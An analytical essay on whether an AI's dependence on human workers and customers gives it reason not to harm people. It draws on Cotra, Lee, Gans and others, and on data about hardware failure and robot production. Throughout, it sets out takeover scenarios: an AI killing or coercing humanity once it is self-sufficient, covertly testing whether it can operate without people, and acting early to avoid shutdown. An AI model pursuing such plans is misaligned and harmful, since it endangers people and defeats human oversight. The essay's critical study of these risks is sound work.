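# Would an AI that makes its money from people have reason not to harm them?

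## The argument that AI needs people, step by step

The dependence argument is the claim that an AI has reason not to harm humans if it needs them as customers or workers. People usually offer it as a reply to the fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. The argument starts from the fact that AI systems run on chips in data centres. The chips use electricity and wear out, and people run the power stations, do the repairs and make the replacements. People also buy what AI produces, and their money pays for the electricity, repairs and new chips. On this view, an AI that killed or ruined people would defeat its own purposes, whatever they were.

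The English writer Samuel Butler made an early version of this argument in 1863, in a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, was signed "Cellarius". Butler imagined machines as humanity's successors and expected them to treat people much as people treat horses and dogs, with kindness, because "their existence is as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals". People would feed the machines, mend them and help them reproduce. Butler also saw that this dependence could end, since machines might one day reproduce without help and people were already using machines to make machines. The letter was at least half joking, but it ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, so Butler did not present the dependence as much of a comfort.

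### How its supporters put it

Modern versions of the argument describe the supply chain an AI would depend on. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, published a reply to a scenario in which everyone on Earth falls over dead in the same second. An AI that caused this would lose the people who run the electricity grid. Its graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, last about five to seven years, and much of the knowledge needed to make new ones is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. The AI could perhaps learn the work first, but it would have to practise to be sure, and people would notice that far more easily than a hidden intention. The reply covers only an AI with long-term goals, because one that is indifferent to what happens after the killing has no reason to avoid causing its own end.

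In *Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the pseudonymous blogger apxhard bases the case on uncertainty instead. Any AI with a goal has to stay in existence to pursue it, so it has to know what keeps it in existence. That includes data centres and power stations, the factories that make fans and cables, the suppliers of those factories, and so on without end. Replacing everyone in this supply chain with robots would mean risking its existence on a plan that nobody can test in advance. A cautious AI would leave the arrangement alone and keep people content, since unhappy people start wars and rebellions that might break something it needs.

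The argument also applies to people as customers, since a business that kills its customers loses its income. A version that circulates on internet forums adds self-preservation. In this version, a clever AI that wanted to survive would open a cryptocurrency wallet, find a way to earn money, and run quietly in the cloud, paying its own server bills. It would then have a stake in human society continuing.

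*The Silicon Leash*, by another pseudonymous writer, dnhkng, is the fullest attempt to combine the arguments that AI needs people as workers and as customers. Dnhkng estimates that a superintelligent AI would depend on the human-run chip industry for at least 10 to 20 years. It would need engineers to keep the factories productive and consumers whose demand pays for new generations of chips. *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, by the biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026), gives the popular version of the argument. Stock says people already work hard to build server farms, mine rare earths and expand the power supply, and they do it cheaply and voluntarily. He asks why any intelligent machine would want to get rid of such helpers.

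### Whose profit?

A profit-motivated AI is one that makes decisions to earn money. The money can belong to an owner, to a firm the AI runs, or to the AI itself, and the argument changes depending on whose it is.

Most commercial AI earns money for an owner, who pays for the electricity it uses. A sales agent or a trading program pursues profit because a person or a company gave it that goal. The system itself gains nothing from having customers next year, so any reason to protect them is the owner's. For such systems, the dependence argument amounts to the familiar claim that sensible businesses look after their market.

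In an AI-run firm, the AI makes the management decisions as well. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, gave an agent called Luna a shop in San Francisco, a debit card and $100,000, and told it to turn the money into a profitable business. One of the shop's employees told reporters that an AI boss with no humans would not work. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers for the physical tasks, though Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay. Luna's shop needs both staff and shoppers, so it is a fair small example of what supporters of the argument have in mind. But the need belongs to the shop rather than the underlying model. If the business closed, Andon Labs would lose its investment,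 and the model would go on running elsewhere.

The closest fit is an AI with its own funds. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a system of this kind as one that acquires and spends the resources for its own operation, without continuing human participation. An agent becomes self-funding when

expected revenue ≥ cost of model use + tools + cloud servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

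over whatever period one chooses. Conway's Automaton, an open-source agent template that Bankless describes, builds this condition into the software. The program checks its wallet balance as it works, economises when the balance runs low, and stops when it reaches zero. An agent like that needs paying customers in roughly the way an animal needs food. Qu and colleagues found little evidence, as of April 2026, that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions. They also point out that a self-funding agent which still sits on one host's servers stops when the host switches it off, however full its wallet.

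Real systems mix these arrangements. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents on cryptocurrency networks that receive payment into their own wallets and buy their own computing, while a person holds the owner keys, sets the objective and collects the surplus. A wallet automates payments, but according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), it does not make the agent independent, because operators can still shut down the model or the machines it runs on.

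The claim that killing people would be suicide applies only to an AI whose own continuation matters to its goals. The AI doesn't need a profit motive, since one that wanted only to prove theorems would depend on the grid just as much. The claim that dead people buy nothing applies to whoever wants the income, and only for as long as they want it. A tool told to maximise this quarter's sales has no stake in the next decade's customers. The two claims become one only for a self-funding agent, because its customers' money buys its electricity.

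### The premises

Spelled out, the argument has five premises.

1. AI needs human work to keep running.
2. AI needs human buyers to earn the money it runs on.
3. Nothing can replace the workers or the buyers at an acceptable price.
4. Whoever needs people avoids harming them.
5. What holds for humanity as a whole holds for each person.

If all five premises are true, a profit-motivated AI has reason not to harm anyone. Each could be false for a different reason.

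AI clearly needs human work today, but it may not always. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, uses the term self-sufficient AI for systems with enough factories, mines and robots to maintain and multiply themselves if all humans were gone. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in remarks reported by MIT Sloan that AI may keep people "for a while to keep the power stations running, but after that, maybe not". Even Stock, who does not believe in AI doom, describes how an AI could stop needing people by waiting a hundred years while they built robots and trained them to do every human job.

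An AI might no longer need human buyers if machines came to produce and trade only among themselves. It could also do without buyers by stealing computing time instead of paying for it.

The premise about price matters more than the first two because they describe only the present. AI Impacts and apxhard both defend it by pointing to the risk of replacing people too early. A commenter on the AI Impacts post objected that it overstates the AI's difficulties by overlooking obvious partial remedies, and the objection has some merit. An AI could turn on people before it had a working chip factory if it had enough chips, fuel and robots to last until it built one. Existing stocks would also last much longer if human demand for electricity and hardware vanished. The premise also depends on what "acceptable" means. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*,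 on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that for a superintelligence people would almost never be the most efficient means to anything. Some economists would answer with comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one does everything better.

Being needed does not always lead to good treatment. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of hens in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*. People have no better source of eggs, but the cheapest way to get the most eggs turned out to be the factory farm. apxhard's own essay contains a human example. Its list of things an AI could not do without includes a mine in the Congo where five-year-olds haul up cobalt. Those children are as necessary as anyone else in the supply chain, but they still work in the mine.

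The argument still has to show that an AI that needs humanity also needs each person. A shop needs customers, but it can lose any particular one. Similarly, an AI that needed only a tenth of the world's eight billion people as workers and buyers would have no economic reason to spare the rest.

### Which harms?

Much of the disagreement about the argument comes from leaving "harm" undefined. Harm can be divided into four grades. The first is cheating, which here includes neglect, such as leaving a dangerous fault unrepaired. The second is impoverishment, the loss of jobs, savings or land. The third is coercion, which ranges from surveillance to forced labour, and the fourth is death.

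An AI that depends on people has more reason to avoid killing them than to avoid harming them in other ways. It has the most reason to avoid killing everyone at once, because that would permanently remove every worker and buyer. AI Impacts makes this argument, which is strong as long as machines cannot maintain themselves.

The argument that AI needs people is much weaker against coercion than against extinction, because a captive worker can still work. An AI that badly needed a few thousand chip engineers might have more reason to confine them than one that did not need them. AI Impacts concedes that an AI could try to enslave or perfectly persuade the people with the relevant skills, though it adds that this would be hard to do to all of them. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) formally models an acquisitive AI that holds back from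 taking everything. When people have no rival AI to flee to, the AI still has a stake in what they produce and becomes, in Thompson's words, "a rational autocrat rather than a ravager". This result is reassuring about extinction, but the people in the model still live under an autocrat.

Impoverishment is an awkward case because people who become too poor to buy things can still work. *The Silicon Leash* forecasts that AI will automate about 70% of service work by 2035, and that the resulting unemployment will destroy the consumer demand on which the chip industry depends. The AI's spread would therefore ruin the customers it needs. dnhkng concludes that the two sides would have to negotiate a settlement, which implies that mutual need does not produce one by itself.

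An AI's need for paying customers protects them least against cheating, because a cheated customer is still alive, has money, and may never find out. The forum story about the AI that quietly pays its server bills lists fraud, spam and remote work as ways it might earn the money.

An ordinary AI could also need some people and harm others. Suppose an AI-run firm operates a data centre with eighty technicians and sells its services abroad. The data centre draws so much groundwater that the wells in the nearest village run dry. The firm has good reason to treat its technicians decently and its customers honestly. But the villagers neither work for it nor buy from it, so the dependence argument gives it no reason to stop pumping.

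### Gans's argument from the other side

The economist Joshua Gans reaches a similar conclusion by starting instead from people's need for AI. At a conference on the economics of advanced AI, Chad Jones of Stanford had argued for spending heavily to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. By one estimate, society should spend about 5% of GDP on this. Gans observed that the only known method is to slow AI development drastically, and that nobody is doing so because AI is worth too much. He argued that this also affects whether an AI would have a reason to attack. In the usual account, a superintelligence attacks because it believes that people threaten its existence, but people who profit so much from an AI have no wish to threaten it, so it has no need to attack them.

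Gans acknowledges that the argument holds only while the AI is economically valuable to us, which may cease to be true. This condition is also harder to meet than it looks, because people can value AI in general and still threaten a particular system, as developers do whenever they replace an old model with a better one. If the value goes to a few owners while other people lose their livelihoods, those people have good reason to want the machines turned off. The argument also considers only self-defence as a motive for harm. An AI that wanted people's land or electricity would have a reason to harm them even if they had never threatened it.

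Gans's condition is also tied to the dependence argument. An AI is valuable to people while it works for them, and a self-funding AI works for them because it needs their money. Once it could do without their money and labour, it would have less reason to spare them. It might also stop working for them, which would give them less reason to leave it running.

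## The human work that keeps AI running, and what would replace it

How long AI will need people depends on what they do for it and how soon machines could do the same work. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra traces the supply chain behind a running AI model back to mines that produce very pure quartz. If people stopped working at the mines, the model might not be affected for years, but if they stopped working at the power stations, it could go down within hours.

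### From the mine to the running model

Mining and wafer-making are the furthest removed from the model. Miners dig out quartz and metal ores, and drivers and ships' crews move them around the world. Wafer makers melt purified silicon in quartz crucibles, pull it into a single large crystal and slice the crystal into discs. If all these people stopped work tomorrow, the chip factories would use up their stocks of materials in weeks or months, and then nobody could make new chips. Within the year, that would hurt a company trying to expand, but a model already in service would run normally until its chips began to wear out.

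In chip factories, machines already carry and etch the wafers. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, told Asterisk that he expects most of the routine work there to be automated by now. The factories still need people who know how to fix the machines when they break down, day or night. Without those people, the supply of new chips would run out within a few months.

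Data centres take a lot of manual work to build. ThinkSet's *The Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) describes a severe shortage of electricians, plumbers and cooling technicians in the United States, which is delaying projects. Robots do some of the heavy, repetitive jobs. At a solar site in Louisiana that will help power Meta's largest data centre, ten 72-ton robots drive nearly 1,000 steel piles into the ground each day (Ticong, *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*, 2026). Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) predicts that robots will spread from construction to patrols and sensor checks, and later to handling equipment. Eventually, designers may lay out whole buildings for robots.

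In a finished data centre, technicians replace failed parts, swap cables and look after the cooling. Meta is testing robots for some of this work, including swapping network cables, restarting servers, reseating hardware and cutting power to equipment, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). But Techstrong.it reports that Meta has concluded robots are not yet suited to the extensive cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. Some of the most advanced AI hardware therefore still needs human technicians. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed more than 800 data-centre owners and operators, found that more than half have trouble finding qualified candidates. The operators trust AI most with lower-risk jobs such as analysing sensor data. Without technicians, a data centre would lose capacity over months, or much faster if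 its cooling failed.

Electricity is the most urgent need. Coal plants typically keep several weeks of fuel on site, gas plants depend on a pipeline that people have to maintain, and nuclear reactors run for a year or two between refuellings. Any of them could shut down much sooner if nobody was there to deal with a fault. Grid operators also have to match supply to demand continuously, and line crews repair the damage after storms. Many data centres have emergency diesel generators, usually with enough fuel for a few days. Even with these people at work, power problems are the leading cause of the serious outages that Donnellan and colleagues recorded.

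### How long the machines would last

Suppose that everyone stopped work but the electricity stayed on. If a fraction *f* of the chips fails each year and nobody repairs them, the share still working after *t* years is

(1 − *f*)^*t*

At a failure rate of 10% a year, about 73% of the chips would still work after three years and 35% after ten.

The 10% is only an illustration, and measured rates vary enormously. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at Meta that used about 32,000 graphics processors (GPUs). The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and hardware faults caused 78% of them. That is about 0.65 hardware faults per server per year. If each server had eight GPUs, a common design, the rate was about 8% per GPU per year, close to the illustrative 10%.

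A restart clears some faults, so an interruption doesn't always mean a dead chip. But one fault can also disable a whole server. If every hardware fault at Meta had permanently disabled a server, only about half the servers would have been left after a year, and one in seven after three.

Other failure rates are much higher or much lower. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM's experience of failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many faults needing repair by the manufacturer. The most encouraging figure for an AI without human help comes from Microsoft, which sealed a data centre in a steel vessel and left it on the seabed for about two years. Six of the 855 servers failed, compared with eight of 135 in a parallel test on land, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center*. Microsoft's *Project Natick* likewise puts the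 failure rate at one-eighth of that on land. But these were ordinary servers in a cold, sealed container, and AI servers run much hotter.

The table treats every failure as permanent.

| Rate of loss | Working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35% a year (Microsoft's underwater servers) | over 99% | 99% | 97% |
| 8% a year (Meta's hardware faults, per GPU) | 92% | 78% | 43% |
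| 10% a year (illustration) | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 2% a month (IBM, low end) | 78% | 48% | 9% |
| 5% a month (IBM, high end) | 54% | 16% | under 1% |

An AI could make its supply of hardware last longer by keeping some of it switched off as spares. *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned*, an essay by someone who had worked on Google's data-centre hardware, argues that most people have no idea how often computers break. A commenter replied that a cluster with enough spares could run for a decade without maintenance, because fans, disks and capacitors fail before the silicon does. Meta's figures don't support the claim about silicon. In its servers, the parts that are hardest to make were also among the least reliable. The memory built into the GPUs caused 23% of the interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues counted and faulty GPU computation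 another 7%, while solid-state disks caused 4% and cooling 0.3%.

Still, the commenter is right that an AI would not need all of its chips. Even at a loss of 5% a month, about one chip in 500 would still work after ten years, so an AI that started with millions would have thousands left.

Some faults can be fixed without new parts, if they are noticed. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs. Each machine was available 99.5% of the time, with engineers there to reset, reboot and replace hardware. One memory error lasted 17 days because nothing was monitoring for it, so nobody reset the GPU. Software could take over much of the monitoring and resetting, but it could not replace hardware.

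Three years after the last grid operator stopped work, 73% of the chips might still function but have no electricity. A fall in human demand could make fuel last longer, but the grid would first have to get through that huge change without operators. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries would have a better chance of staying on, but only until the panels, batteries or cooling needed repair.

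### Self-sufficient AI and three thresholds

Cotra counts an AI as self-sufficient only if it can both maintain itself and multiply without people, so lasting a few years on old chips would not be enough. She points out in Planned Obsolescence that the robots and factories must also already be in place. If people were still running the power stations, an AI clever enough to run them all might not manage to take over the work before the power failed.

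In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra proposes three thresholds for how far machines have taken over a sector of the economy. Each depends on what would happen to output if people, or machines, suddenly disappeared.

A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines alone can produce anything at all. No major sector has ever clearly done so. Tractors and harvesters have raised farm yields enormously, but if people vanished, no crops would be harvested. A sector reaches *parity* when losing the AI systems would slow it down more than losing the people, though people may still be better at many tasks. It reaches *supremacy* when output would rise if people left. Chess has already reached this stage, because a person working with a chess program can match its play only by accepting every move it suggests.

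An AI's dependence on people would protect them less as machines got better at the work of making and powering AI. Until machines reached adequacy at every stage of that work, an AI that killed everyone would sooner or later stop running. An AI that could do everything except make wafers, for example, would still run out of chips. Past adequacy, the AI would survive but lose whatever people had been adding to its output. That loss would shrink as machines improved, and at supremacy it would become a gain.

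Cotra expects AI research to pass the thresholds before AI production does. She guesses that research will reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. After that, AI would come to run mines, factories and power stations, as companies built enough robots and other machinery for it to operate. If she is right, AI will for a time design better chips than any engineer can but still need people to keep the chip factory running. The dependence argument would matter most then, because AI would be very capable but unable to survive alone.

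### The debate between Cotra and Lee

In their Asterisk debate, Cotra said self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee put the chance at under 10% within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he saw a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

Much of the disagreement is about robots. Lee thinks the bodies of today's humanoid robots are not good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra thinks poor control software limits robots more than poor bodies do, as it did with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could get much more work out of existing bodies.

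Hardware makers are working on touch as well. AgiLink, a spin-off of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, has produced more than 15,000 robot hands and now offers one with touch sensors over its entire surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*. This partly answers Lee, but a hand with good sensors may still be too clumsy or fragile for an electrician's work.

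Lee puts even more weight on repair. A human body heals its own cuts and can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is useless in most jobs even if it moves perfectly. His example is Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels. They seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them six years earlier, but they still haven't. He suspects maintenance and thin profit margins were part of the reason.

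He also expects the last 1% of many tasks to need people for a long time. It is usually cheaper to bolt a simple robot to the factory floor and pay someone to bring it parts than to build a machine that can do everything. The leftover jobs are scattered around the world, in crawl spaces, up telephone poles and at the bottom of mines. If a mine in Chile needs a person for one job in a hundred, that person has to be in Chile. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robots, which she thinks will learn a broad range of physical tasks together, much as language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions from a single course of training.

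An AI that did without people would also have to replace the unwritten knowledge of chip engineers. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to get the factories going again. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on the work, because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could learn the rest by trial and error.

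Lee questioned how well automating chip factories would pay. It saves wages, but if staff aren't what limits a factory's production, it won't add much output. Cotra answered that the profit lies in building more factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips, already can't supply as many as AI companies want, and a shortage of trained staff makes it hard to build factories elsewhere. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable but was still unsure whether robots were the way to get them. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* supports Cotra on the incentive. It predicts that trillions of dollars will go into chip production once more chips mean more AI workers, whose earnings pay for still more chips.

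Lee's argument about unwritten knowledge is good against a sudden break with humanity, but weaker against gradual automation, where experts could still correct the machines learning their jobs. His point about the last 1% is harder to answer, because an AI isn't self-sufficient if even one essential task still needs people. But he may be counting tasks that an AI wouldn't need. People need hospitals, supermarkets and millions of different products, and an AI that only had to maintain itself could drop most of them. It could also redesign the rest to suit clumsy robots. Lee himself suggested that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if machines had bigger knobs.

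Cotra also thinks AI might become self-sufficient without humanoid robots, by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves as living cells do. Lee thought a clever enough AI would probably find a technology like this, but that it might take decades to develop.

### Robot production in 2026

Both said the number and quality of humanoid robots could change their minds. Lee said a rapid rise in numbers would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good.

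Production of humanoid robots is rising fast. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that makers produced roughly 16,000 in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Market analysts at Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The exact figures are uncertain, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three counts for the first half of the year: 19,100, more than 22,000, and more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone.

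Humanoid robots mostly don't do the work that keeps AI running. More than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research and the production of training data, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026*. Vedomosti reports that their use in factories and warehouses was still largely experimental. Ordinary industrial robots are far more common, with five million in operation worldwide, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). But that is only about one and a half robots for every hundred factory workers, and most of them repeat a single task in one place.

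A rough calculation shows how far there is to go. Cotra's guess is that tens of millions of people keep today's AI running. Suppose the number is 30 million and that a capable robot, working day and night, replaces three of them. AI would then need 10 million robots. The number of robots in use eventually settles at

yearly production × average working life

At the 2026 rate of about 50,000 humanoid robots a year, and with a working life of five years, the number in use would level off at about 250,000. The research firm IDC forecasts shipments of 750,000 in 2030, according to Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı*. If shipments stayed at that level, the number in use would eventually reach nearly four million.

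Much faster growth is possible if robots become really useful. Denain and Rivière concluded that if demand exploded at the end of 2027, makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The present supply is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

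If factories made 5 million robots a year and each worked for five years, there would eventually be 25 million robots, more than enough for the 10 million jobs in the example. If each lasted only six months, there would never be more than 2.5 million. Lee's worry about repair therefore matters as much as the production figures. The average price of a humanoid is falling, from $37,000 to $29,600 according to Yeniçağ, but a cheap robot that soon breaks can cost more per hour of work than an expensive one that lasts.

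### Machines that build machines

All these estimates assume that people run the robot factories. If robots could run them, production could grow much faster. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes this growth in three stages.

The first is AI-directed human labour. Workers wear cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do and reorganises the factory around them. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better guidance would double what each worker produces, better management would triple what each firm produces, and office workers who had lost their jobs to AI would double the number of manual workers.

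In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Forethought estimates that the robot population would first double in about a year. US manufacturers produce goods each year worth roughly half as much as their buildings and machinery, so they would need about two years to reproduce them. Running the factories day and night under better direction would cut that to a year or less. In the final stage, microscopic machines copy themselves. Forethought used animals to estimate a limit on how fast the machines could multiply. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. These estimates are rough, and Forethought published them as a research note to get comments.

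*The AI Industrial Explosion*, an analysis from 2026, reaches a similar figure for the robot stage from US government data on what each of 398 industries buys from the others. With a single industry, the calculation would be

*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) / *k*

where *g* is the yearly growth rate, *a* the share of output that goes on materials, *d* the share that replaces worn-out equipment and *k* the value of the equipment needed for each dollar of yearly output. If materials and replacements take 40% of output and *k* is 1, the growth rate is 0.6. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, or a little over a year.

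With all 398 industries, the doubling time is 1.2 years at today's operating hours. It rises to 2.1 years if robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected. Running plants around the clock would speed growth up, while poorer ores, cleaner energy and construction delays would slow it down, and together these changes would bring the figure back to about 1.2 years. If people also consumed part of the output, the doubling time would be around two years.

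Both analyses begin after AI has learned to do all human work, so neither can settle whether Cotra or Lee is right about when that will happen. *The AI Industrial Explosion* says that predictions of slow growth may be correct if full automation never comes. It also says that the US economy currently has too few machine makers and metalworks for the fastest growth, and that changing this would take several years. But the calculations suggest that AI would not stay barely self-sufficient for long. If a million capable robots doubled in number every year, there would be a billion in about a decade, or sooner if the robots got better at building robots.

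### Does dependence prevent harm or postpone it?

An AI could turn on people before it had a chip factory if it expected to build one before its existing chips ran out. Suppose Lee is right that restarting the chip industry would take decades. At a loss of 10% a year, 12% of the chips would be left after twenty years, which might be enough to run the rebuilding. At 2% a month, the lower of IBM's rates, less than 1% would be left. The AI would also need power and capable robots from the start, so acting with the robots of 2026 would be an enormous risk.

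The risk to the AI would fall as people built more robots. The AI researcher Richard Ngo made this point to the writer who had worked on Google's hardware, in an exchange quoted in *You are Underestimating The Likelihood*. He thought the fragility of machines was a good argument against suddenly killing everyone, but not against gradually automating everyone away. The writer agreed that this might well happen, but imagined people merging with machines over a century and saw nothing bad in that. One commenter asked why the AI would replace people with improved versions of themselves rather than with robots that simply did as it wanted. The writer's argument relies only on the AI's need for repairs, which robots could do, so it gives the AI no reason to choose improved people.

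The dependence argument also covers only an AI with long-term goals, and an AI like that can easily wait ten years for robots to take over the work. It might not wait, mainly because of the risk that people would replace it or switch it off first. It would then have to choose between acting too early and never getting the chance. Its dependence on people makes acting early much less attractive, which gives people real protection for the next few years.

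An AI that relied on people would also have a reason to stop relying on them, because they could strike, make mistakes or cut off its power. Similarly, a country that relies on one foreign supplier for its chips treats that supplier carefully while it pays for factories at home. The AI could reduce the risk without attacking anyone, for example by ordering more robots or recommending that its owners invest in them.

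An owner who cares only about profit will automate whatever machines can do more cheaply, because wages cost money and vacancies delay projects. A profit-motivated AI could therefore become independent of people without anyone wanting that for its own sake. Companies now employ people because it is profitable, and they are investing in machines that could replace those people for the same reason. Cotra predicts in Planned Obsolescence that AI companies, chipmakers and their suppliers will race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it. She doubts that regulation or habit would hold the AI industry back by more than a couple of years. Her forecast may be too confident about power stations and mines, which change more slowly than software companies, but their owners have the same incentive to automate.

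People could decide to keep some of the work for themselves. Cotra mentions a case in which AI can run power stations but people still build and maintain them. AI would then depend on people because people had chosen to keep it that way, and this dependence could continue to protect them even after AI became able to do the work. But the choice would cost money, and every company or country that made it would be at a disadvantage against those that did not.

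### How many people does AI need?

AI's dependence on people will probably shrink long before it ends. Cotra's figure of tens of millions is a guess, and she would like someone to map the whole chain and count how many people could die today without affecting AI. That count would help show how many people an AI would have a practical reason to keep alive.

Thirty million people are about 0.4% of the world's population, but an AI that needed them would have reason to protect many others too. Engineers and miners need food, medicine, schools for their children and a reasonably peaceful society, and someone has to train their successors. An AI that needs tens of millions of skilled people in dozens of countries more or less has to keep those countries functioning.

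If the AI needed only a few thousand workers, very little of this would apply. A few warehouses of food could feed them for years, and they could live in one place without a wider economy around them. The workforce would be about a ten-thousandth of its earlier size, but the number of people needed to support it could fall even further, from hundreds of millions to almost nobody.

A large workforce is also harder to control. Tens of millions of workers in different countries can share information, go on strike or refuse to cooperate, and no one can bribe or threaten them all. Cotra worries most about the point when AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, because a small group of willing or coerced workers would then be enough. How an AI would treat people it needed but could force to work is a separate question.

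Cotra and Lee disagree about how few people AI could need before it became fully self-sufficient. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be able to support an AI civilisation with millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are spread across so many places. If Lee is right, most of the protection people get from being needed would last until robots could do nearly everything, whereas on Cotra's view it could be mostly gone years earlier.

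Workers' bargaining power depends on their skill as well as their number. Lee accepts that an AI could direct workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way. This is Forethought's first stage, and it would make each worker easier to replace even while AI still needed millions of them. A chip engineer with thirty years of experience can bargain because few others know the job, but almost anyone could replace a worker who follows instructions from an earpiece. That worker could lose most of their income without the AI losing any of the labour it needs.

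There may be no clear moment when AI stops needing people. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work, people still do scattered odd jobs, and nobody is sure whether the machines could manage without them. A cautious AI might leave people alone during that period because it would be unsure too. But it could test this by running one factory or power station at a time without people, and each test would look like ordinary automation to the owners.

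## Whether an economy can run without human customers

An AI that could do all its own work might still need people to buy what it sold. Sales pay for its chips and electricity, so an AI that ruined its customers could lose both. It would no longer have this reason not to harm people if other machines could be its customers, or if it could get chips and electricity without selling anything.

### Who pays for AI in 2026

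Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish its accounts when it applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, about half of it in the third quarter (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026). Most of this came from businesses. Customers that spend at least $100,000 a year brought in 74% of revenue in the first half of the year (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO*, 2026), and the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of the nine-month total (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, 2026).

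Households contribute much less revenue. In 2025 Anthropic earned about $3.8 billion from customers who paid by usage and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Even if all subscribers were private individuals, their payments made up only about a sixth of revenue. By contrast, OpenAI earned most of its revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions in late 2024, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* (2025).

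Investors also pay for AI, but their share varies by company. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used about $9 billion of investors' money. Its revenue since the start of 2023 was about $21 billion, according to Financial Express, so customers had supplied roughly 70% of the money it had used. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its spending at $34 billion. On those figures, customers covered less than 40% of OpenAI's costs, and it needed investors for much of the rest.

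Investors fund AI companies because they expect revenue from customers later. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion in the coming years, almost all of it on computing. That is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It can keep those promises only if sales keep growing or investors keep expecting them to.

Some of the money circulates among technology companies. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, rent computing power to it, sell its models through their cloud services and compete with it. But these companies still need outside buyers. Anthropic sold 47% of its output through the cloud services in 2025, and the buyers were other businesses with customers of their own.

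### Why business spending leads back to people

Household spending makes up about two thirds of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States and about 40% in China. The rest is investment, government spending and exports minus imports. GDP leaves out what businesses buy from each other and use up in production, because the price of the final product already includes it.

Suppose an insurance company pays an AI company $1 million a year to process claims and recovers the money from its policyholders. If the policyholders disappeared, the insurer would have no claims to process and no premiums to pay the AI company with. The AI company would lose the insurer's business, so it depends on people even though its customer is a company.

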